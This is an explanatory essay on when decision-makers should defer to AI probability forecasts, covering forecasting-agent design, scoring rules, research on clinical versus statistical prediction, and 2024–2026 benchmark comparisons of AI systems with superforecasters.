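# When decision-makers should defer to AI forecasts, and how much

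## What does it mean to defer to a forecast?

A probability forecast estimates how likely a future event is, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The event must be defined precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened. For example, "Will Spain's borrowing costs improve?" is too vague, but "Will Spain's ten-year government bond yield less than France's at the close on December 31, 2025?" leaves little room for dispute. For a long time such forecasts came from people, or from statistical models that each handled one kind of question. Now a language model with a search engine can produce one on almost any subject within minutes, and on some public tests the best of these AI forecasters score about as well as the best humans.

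Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, with 212 sources, after five minutes and at a cost of $8. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person chosen for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) gave 5 to 10%. This agreement is not yet evidence of accuracy, because the outcome won't be known until 2040 and all three forecasts may be based on the same discouraging history of cold vaccines.

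If a reader's estimate was 30% before seeing the system's forecast of 7%, deferring means moving towards 7% because the system gave that number, and deferring fully means adopting it outright. A reader who instead lowers the estimate because the sources show that more than 200 viruses cause colds has been persuaded, which is slightly different from deferring. In practice the two mix, and most experiments on advice cannot separate them.

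### How an AI forecaster reaches its number

The simplest AI forecaster is a language model that receives a question and returns a probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places this at the bottom of a scale. Higher up, the system runs in a loop. It picks an action, such as a web search or a calculation, reads the result, updates its notes, and then either repeats the loop or submits a forecast.

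*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that records a probability at each step, along with the evidence for and against, so an outsider can see how the estimate changes. One test question asked whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. One run started at 50%. Its first search suggested that renaming attempts usually fail, and the estimate fell to 5%. It rose to 65% after the model found the executive order and learned that Google Maps had already changed its label. Several more searches turned up nothing decisive. At submission, the model for the first time combined two details it had already seen: the site uses fixed map images, and somebody has to edit them by hand. It submitted 28%. WorldAtlas did not make the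 change by the deadline.

Some designers give the research more structure. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) instructs the model to set a base probability first, then look for independent factors not reflected in it, and multiply the odds for each one. For example, a base probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and a factor that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 4, or 33%.

Another method is to break the question into smaller ones. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a system write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions, research and forecast them, and use the results in the final forecast. Average error, measured by the Brier score defined below, fell from 0.141 to 0.132. Some of this modest gain may come from timing, because the sub-questions were researched two days after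 the main ones.

Most serious systems also run each forecast several times, because single runs are unstable. Murphy's system ran the WorldAtlas question five times. The run that caught the point about fixed images gave 28%, but the other four missed it, and the average of all five was 57%, a good deal worse. Over 400 questions, though, averaging more runs improved the scores. If a leader asks only once, the forecast they defer to depends partly on which search path the system happened to take.

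How best to pool the runs is less settled. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that a language model asked to weigh the separate forecasts and pick a final number did worse than a plain average, because it gave outliers too much weight. They got better results from a supervisor agent that looks for where the runs disagree and searches for facts to resolve the disagreements. Murphy tried this method in preliminary tests and found the plain average better. Repeating one model also has limits. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models make highly correlated predictions, so a model with different errors adds more than another run of a similar one.

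Some systems end with a statistical correction. According to Alur and colleagues, language models hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% where 85% would be right, so their system moves its pooled forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Murphy found no clear overall gain from a similar correction with the strongest model in that study, so the need for it may vary by model.

### Calibration, discrimination and scores

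A forecaster can have good calibration, good discrimination, or both. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 30%, about 30% occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

In an invented example, a shipping company asks two analysts, Ada and Ben, which of ten ports will have a strike this quarter.

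| Port | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Ada | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, since three ports in ten had strikes, but her forecasts don't help the company decide which ships to reroute. Ben separates the ports perfectly, but his numbers are badly off. Strikes came every time he said 60% and never when he said 50%. If that pattern held over a longer record, the company could convert his numbers into better ones. It could not make Ada's forecasts useful this way, because she gave all ten ports the same number.

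The Brier score takes in both qualities. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Ada scores 0.21 and Ben 0.223, so Ben comes out slightly worse in spite of having spotted every strike. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the standard way of splitting the score:

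Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen, so it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both analysts. Ada's miscalibration and discrimination terms are both zero. Ben's score adds 0.223 for miscalibration and subtracts 0.21 for discrimination.

Real systems can also differ in which is better calibrated and which is better at discriminating, though less sharply. On about 1,500 questions, Bosse and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 (a miscalibration of 0.015 against 0.018) but worse at discriminating (0.067 against 0.076). GPT-5 had the better overall score (0.149 against 0.155, where lower is better).

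The score's inventor already had Ada's case in view. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten rain forecasts for a period in which it rained three times, and showed that a forecaster with no skill in telling one occasion from another does best by saying 30% every time. The paper warns that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because the most useful ones lie near 0% and 100%. (Brier's original scale runs from 0 to 2, so older figures can be double the modern ones.)

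The main alternative is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better. Here are the scores on the WorldAtlas question under both rules, for the sceptical run and the average of the five. The answer was no.

| Forecast | Brier, answer no | Log, answer no | Brier, had it been yes | Log, had it been yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
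| 28% | 0.078 | 0.33 | 0.518 | 1.27 |
| 57% | 0.325 | 0.84 | 0.185 | 0.56 |

The Brier and log scores differ sharply in how they penalize forecasts that are nearly certain and wrong. If a forecast gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log penalty is 4.6, and it would be infinite if the forecast were 100%.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.16 from reporting 80%, 0.17 from reporting 70% and 0.20 from reporting 100%. The expected Brier score worsens by the square of the distance between the report and the belief. Not every plausible rule is proper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that if the score were just the probability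 placed on the actual outcome, forecasters would do best by saying 0% or 100% every time.

None of these numbers is the same as "percent correct". A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but has said almost nothing. Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions. The comparison also needs many questions, because a single outcome can't show whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%.

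### Measuring how far people move

Psychologists study deference with the judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees advice, and then gives a revised estimate. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows this pattern with AI advice. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then answered again.

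When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say a purchasing director puts the chance that a supplier misses a deadline at 40%. The AI forecast is 80%, and the director moves to 50%. The weight of advice is the director's 10-point move divided by the 40-point gap between the estimates, or 0.25. Staying at 40% would give a weight of 0, and adopting 80% would give 1.

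An average ratio of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that one person in four adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore measures separately whether participants changed their answer and, if they did, how far they moved. The ratio can also be extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a move from 50 to 55 on advice of 52 gives a weight of 2.5. In a forecasting task, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes cases where the advice and first estimate differ by less than five units, and clips the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. The average weight on a human expert's advice is then 0.44. A pooled estimate from the same experiment, in which large gaps count for more, is 0.55.

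Capping the weight on advice at 1 can hide good reasoning. If a judge's forecast is 70% and an adviser with quite separate evidence says 75%, the judge may be right to go above 75%, which implies a weight greater than 1.

A more basic limit is that the weight of advice measures how far someone moved towards a forecast, but not whether moving that far was wise. Suppose the director had gone halfway, to 60%. If the AI forecaster has a long, well-calibrated record on late deliveries and the director was guessing, the right number may be 80%, and halfway is too little. If the supplier's chief executive has just told the director privately that the goods are already on a ship, even 40% may be too high, and any move upwards is a mistake. The weight is 0.5 in both cases, but the right weight depends on how accurate each party is and on error correlation, which is how far the two tend to be wrong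 in the same direction on the same questions.

Experiments can directly measure how much people defer to advice, but observing people can't show how much they should defer. A third issue is whether they defer more on the questions where the advice deserves it.

### One average, several kinds of mistake

Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. This matters because a person who distrusts a system may still follow its advice to save time, and a questionnaire about trust would miss that.

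Events forecast at 80% should fail to happen one time in five, so a single failure doesn't make the forecast wrong. It makes more sense to call advice right or wrong over a group of questions, according to whether it proves better or worse than the person's own estimates.

Imagine a manager who starts at 50% on ten questions and sees an AI forecast of 90% on each. Five are about court rulings, and all five events happen. Five are about private merger talks, and none do. Here are three ways of using the advice:

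| What the manager does | Weight on rulings | Weight on mergers | Average weight | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes halfway every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Adopts it on rulings only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Adopts it on mergers only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

The manager in the bottom row underrelies on the AI for the rulings and overrelies on it for the mergers, about as badly as possible. A study that reported only the average weight would not show this, because the average is the same in every row. Even the halfway policy does worse here than ignoring the AI altogether, which would have scored 0.25. To match the middle row on purpose, the manager needs some sign of which advice is good before the results are in, for instance that merger talks leave very little in public for a search engine to find.

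## Do statistical rules predict better than experts?

The oldest evidence for deferring to a calculation comes from research that began in the 1920s, comparing people's predictions with those of formulas. These formulas were much simpler than a language model and added up a few facts about a person, such as test scores or past offences. In most of the comparisons since then, the formula has predicted at least as well as the trained professional.

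Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* by distinguishing two ways of combining facts into a prediction. In clinical combination, a person considers the facts and reaches a conclusion in their head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In mechanical (or statistical) combination, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table produces the prediction, so the same facts always give the same answer. The procedure can be mechanical even when the facts are subjective. One early scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy counts as mechanical because it combined 30 ratings using fixed weights, though some of the ratings were as impressionistic as whether the patient had an "oral-erotic" character.

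Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace comparisons of statistical rules with experts back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 Illinois parolees. Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

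In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year students' grades with those of an equation. The equation used only an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as accurately as the equation did, and men's grades less accurately.

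Meehl's book covered about 20 such studies. He scored one in the clinicians' favor, but Grove and Meehl later corrected that score, and by their count the statistical method did as well or better in every study.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest review, covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians'. The mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians' were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

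In one version of the count, Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of cases correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the clinician. They looked for something the eight had in common, hoping to find an area where clinicians do better, but found nothing.

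The formula tied with experts just as often as it beat them, so "the formula usually wins" is a little too strong. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favor because it generally costs less. That is reasonable for a parole board with thousands of cases, but less so for someone who is making a single decision and already has an expert to consult.

In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had more information than they did. This should have helped the clinicians, so it cannot explain why they predicted less accurately than the formula, though it may explain some of the studies in which the two did about equally well. More information did not reliably help, however. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview.

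Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reached a similar but milder conclusion about mental health practitioners. Across 92 effect sizes from 67 studies, statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than practitioners. In the most stringent group of studies, with 48 effect sizes, the advantage was 13%. The advantage varied with the kind of prediction, the type of formula and how much information the practitioners and the formulas each had.

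A formula can be more accurate than an expert and still be quite inaccurate. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, quotes a university dean who complained that a formula for graduate admissions had a correlation of only 0.4 with later faculty ratings, against 0.2 for the admissions committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing." (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.) Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown the other 84% to be predictable.

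### Why simple rules do so well

One advantage of statistical rules is that they always give the same prediction from the same data. A clinician may judge the same file differently on two different days because of tiredness, distraction or the case that came before, and this random variation can only reduce accuracy.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, isolated the effect using ratings from 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated 861 psychiatric patients, from least to most likely to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted that person's ratings from the 11 scores. He did this without using the true diagnoses, so the equation was a simplified copy of the psychologist, including any mistaken beliefs about the scores.

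The copies were more accurate than 25 of the 29 psychologists they were based on. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses, and the typical copy's had 0.31. When Goldberg built the copies from only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists 72% of the time.

The gain is small, and Goldberg's mathematics shows why. In slightly simplified form:

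judge's accuracy = (copy's accuracy × fit) + valid judgement the copy misses

Here "fit" is the correlation between the copy's ratings and the judge's own. With the study's averages, the equation is roughly 0.28 = (0.31 × 0.77) + 0.05. The psychologists lost about 0.07 in accuracy by departing from their usual weighting of the scores, but regained about 0.05 because some of those departures reflected real patterns that a simple weighted sum can't capture. They had some of the subtle insight that clinicians claim, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than that insight raised it.

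Averaging also removes inconsistency. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, higher than the typical copy's, and fitting an equation to this average did not improve it further. The best individual psychologist reached 0.39, and a simple formula based on five of the scores reached 0.44.

To test whether the copies work because they capture an expert's wisdom, Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, replaced the expert's weights with random ones. They kept only the direction of each variable, for instance that higher test scores should count in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlations with the true outcomes.

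| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses (laboratory task) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

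Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better than either. The exact weights hardly matter if the variables are good predictors and their weights have the right sign. Fitted weights, which come from past outcomes, are best in principle, but with few cases they partly fit noise. Dawes's rule of thumb is that they need 15 or 20 cases per variable to beat equal weights. Equal weights did better in the grades data, which had 90 students and 10 variables, while fitted weights were clearly better in the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients.

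The figure of 0.19 for the admissions committee is shaky because it rests on only 23 students, all of whom the committee had already chosen to admit. Equal weighting requires first putting the variables on a common scale. If an admissions office adds a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5, the grades have almost no effect. This may be why unweighted sums of raw scores did worse than weighted formulas, as Grove and Meehl report.

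According to Dawes, the expert's contribution is knowing which variables to look at. He describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease in which doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but an equation using the features the doctors had recorded did.

Experts could learn to weigh the evidence better if they got prompt, clear feedback, but many don't get it. Goldberg gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. Feedback can also mislead. Dawes mentions a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, gives it less attention, and gets the small tip that seems to confirm the prediction. Similarly, an admissions officer's chosen students may do well because the graduate programme is good. Under these conditions, years of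 practice may teach little. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) found that experience improved clinicians' accuracy by only 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a more experienced clinician would beat a less experienced one about 53% of the time.

Dawes knew of one published study in which the copies did not beat the experts they were modelled on. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time, against 72% for their copies. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very lopsided financial ratios, and most of the copies then beat the officers. Predicting from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have been right 80% of the time.

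### The broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes override the formula. In his best-known example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible forecaster would lower the estimate. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data used to build it.

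The example works because the new fact is certain, the equation clearly does not include it, and its effect on cinema-going is obvious without a theory of the professor's personality. Few exceptions that experts notice are like this. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has "really changed" is harder to verify, and may partly duplicate information the formula already takes from the prisoner's record.

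Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in a 1989 article in *Science* that when clinicians were free to depart from a formula, they found too many exceptions, and their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. The three thought that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might gain an advantage, but said that nobody had studied this properly.

When an expert reverses some of a rule's yes-or-no predictions, accuracy improves only if more than half of the reversed predictions were wrong. Suppose a rule gets 80 out of 100 predictions right and an expert reverses ten of them. If the expert picks the ten at random, about two will be the rule's mistakes and eight will be correct predictions, so the score falls from 80 to about 74. To break even, five of the ten must be mistakes, which means the expert has to find mistakes at two and a half times the rate of chance. If the rule is right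 95% of the time, the expert has to find them at ten times the rate of chance. An organization can check whether its experts do this by logging every override and comparing how often the overrides and the rule's original predictions turn out to be right.

Dawes also objects that overriding the rule for one person can be unfair to another. If a university admits a student with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score who might have had an equally impressive talent, which no one looked for because the expert was examining the first student's file.

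People also tend to judge a formula by its most visible mistakes. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, even though it made fewer errors than any clinician Goldberg or Dawes knew of. The clinicians' errors were perhaps less obvious.

### From formulas to language models

Grove and Meehl count a computer program as mechanical only if its predictions are exactly reproducible. Most AI forecasters don't meet this definition. Murphy's runs on the WorldAtlas question, for example, gave different forecasts. In this respect AI forecasters are more like Goldberg's psychologists than like a formula, and averaging several runs helps for much the same reason that averaging the psychologists' judgments did.

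The old rules were also transparent. Anyone could read Burgess's list of 21 factors and see what was missing, so it was easy to tell whether a new fact was a broken leg. An AI forecaster with a search engine may already have found the fact and included it in its estimate. A director who hears that a supplier's factory has flooded, and raises the AI's estimated probability of a late delivery, could be counting the flood twice. The director first has to check whether the estimate already reflects the flood, and even a list of sources may not show how much the flood changed it.

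Researchers usually tested these rules on the kind of people they were meant for, but accuracy could still vary a good deal from place to place. The correlation for Goldberg's formula was 0.44 overall, but it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 across seven groups of patients. A leader's questions may differ from an AI forecaster's test questions much more than one hospital's patients differ from another's. The 136 studies mostly concern patients, students, prisoners and employees, for whom there are many similar cases to learn from, and contain little about wars, elections or new technologies.

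Much of this research also scored predictions by correlation, which rewards discrimination and ignores calibration. Ben's port forecasts would get a perfect correlation of 1 despite their poor calibration. Dawes defends the measure by arguing that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, such as the strongest applicants, and that a good ranking is enough for this. But a company deciding whether strike insurance is worth the price also needs calibrated probabilities.

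Counting correct answers can also make equally skilled forecasters look different. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared these rules with doctors' judgement and concluded that the differences probably came from different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A doctor who sends more people for treatment will miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms, even if they are no better or worse at telling the sick from the healthy.

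The largest difference between AI forecasters and statistical formulas is that an AI forecaster chooses what to look for as well as how to combine it. Dawes's claim that no study had shown clinical judgement to be superior applies when both sides work from the same coded information. People had already decided what to measure, which Dawes considered the real skill of experts. Sixty years of research on formulas provides almost no evidence about how well a machine chooses what to look for.

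## How accurate are AI forecasts now?

Live tournaments provide evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are, because an AI forecaster has to find its own information about events that haven't happened yet. The two main comparisons with skilled humans are ForecastBench and FutureEval. By late 2026, the best AI systems and the best people scored too close together on both to tell which was more accurate, but there is a lively dispute about what this means.

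### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute continues to update with new questions. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Software writes the dataset questions from templates and public data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events. Language models have a natural advantage on dataset questions, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

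The superforecasters and today's AI systems answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that 39 superforecasters made all their forecasts on one day, July 21, 2024. The institute therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gave 80% to an event that didn't happen, for a Brier score of 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.49, so the adjusted score is −0.15. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of the forecasters who answered them.

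The institute reports results on the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

Superforecasters led AI systems for a long time. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported an earlier round of results in which the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, still trailed superforecasters. As late as April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May.

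The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) is the source of the claim of overall parity. The institute tested whether each leading system's score was consistent with being exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Two submissions from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

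A high p-value means that the data don't show a clear difference between two forecasters, which doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The human data here are limited, since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, compared with 521 of their dataset questions. Each type of question makes up half of the overall score, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question.

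The institute warned that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December. On November 19, Alexander (2026) still relied on the July figures in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* when declaring that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions.

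### FutureEval

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI forecasts with fresh human forecasts in *FutureEval* (2026). It includes a leaderboard of AI models, tournaments where anyone can enter a bot (an automated forecaster), and a human benchmark. The benchmark uses forecasts from "Pros", whom Metaculus picks for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus asked 173 bots 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

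To form a bot team, Metaculus took the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. This works like a qualifying round, and it prevents bots from getting onto the team through lucky answers to the questions that count. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score on a question is then:

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ Pro team's probability for it)

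A positive score means the bots did better than the Pros, and zero means a tie. For example, if the bots gave an event a 50% chance, the Pros gave it 60% and it happened, the score is 100 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6), or about −18. The last row of the table comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1.

| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
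|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

In the second quarter of 2025, when the Pros gave an outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it about 49%. By summer 2026, they would have given it 59.8%. The confidence intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck, though the small change from spring to summer could easily be.

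However, a company that buys one AI forecaster does not get the median of the ten best. When Metaculus ranked forecasters individually in the summer season, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. The bots had done worse in spring, when Pros took nine of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots entered in the summer season also did worse than the chosen ten, scoring −12.08.

### The Metaculus Cup

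People and bots also compete for money in the Metaculus Cup, which has three seasons a year, with about 50 questions each. Astral Codex Ten reported that humans came first and second in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at only 15%. On August 20, with that Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

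De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. The article describes the Cup results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. With so few questions, luck can move a forecaster many places in the rankings.

Cup rankings can also overstate the skill of an entrant that answers everything. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus reports that one of its own bots, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, inside the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The 32 who beat it were all in that group, and they made up most of it. Metaculus's bots use a short standard prompt, so this result is better evidence about ordinary models than about specialized systems like Preseen's.

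### Is the human benchmark fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, is the most persistent critic of the parity claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made in 2024. Those people mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news comes in.

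The objection is sound for ForecastBench, although the human score there is the median of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's. It is much weaker for FutureEval, where the Pros are current and can talk to one another. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had won every season "by a large margin". Several weeks later, Metaculus published the spring result, which was much closer.

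Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes another problem that some superforecasters have raised. Developers can enter many systems, so one will eventually beat the human score by chance. This is a good reason not to read much into one system's narrow lead, but it is a weaker explanation for the July results, in which systems from three separate developers came close to the superforecasters' overall score. Seventeen submissions also ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board for dataset questions, although some came from the same developer.

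Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to answer. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can predict these largely from sports statistics and climate records, and neither is much like the problems that governments and companies bring to forecasters. Nearly all the evidence also comes from short-term forecasts. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved between January and May, and many of ForecastBench's longer-range questions are still open.

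De Neufville replies that judgement may matter less than forecasters used to think. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do the analysis. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's files. This plausibly explains why AI forecasters have improved. However, short-term tournaments can't show whether the advantage lasts over five or ten years, and it would take separate evidence to show whether a good record carries over to other kinds of question.

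### Do AI forecasters copy the market?

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, which suggests that it did little more than repeat them. A system that mostly repeats market prices is of little use to a leader, who can look them up for free, and it has nothing to copy when a question has no market.

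To find out how much of this goes on, Dominus calculated what a pure copier would score. The institute measures difficulty by the market price on the day forecasts are due, so anyone who submitted that price would have an adjusted score of exactly zero. The price that forecasters see is older and slightly less accurate (a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767), so copying it gives an adjusted score of about +0.0076. In August 2026 these "copier lines" compared with actual scores as follows:

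| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the older price that forecasters see | 70.9 |
| The institute's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

The last two rows come from an experiment in which the institute ran its models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it. The forecasts made without the price were barely more accurate than a forecast of 50% on every question. Providing the price improved them greatly, but they were still less accurate than the price itself.

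Dominus then tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions to see whether its average adjusted score differed significantly from zero. After a correction for the false positives that so many tests would produce, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price, none was significantly better, and the other 85 were not significantly different from it.

Dominus describes the 442 as having done worse than the price they were shown. This is a little harsh, because the test uses the price on the due date, ten days later, so an entry could match the price it was shown and still fail. In a simpler comparison with the older price, without a significance test, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than copying that price would have.

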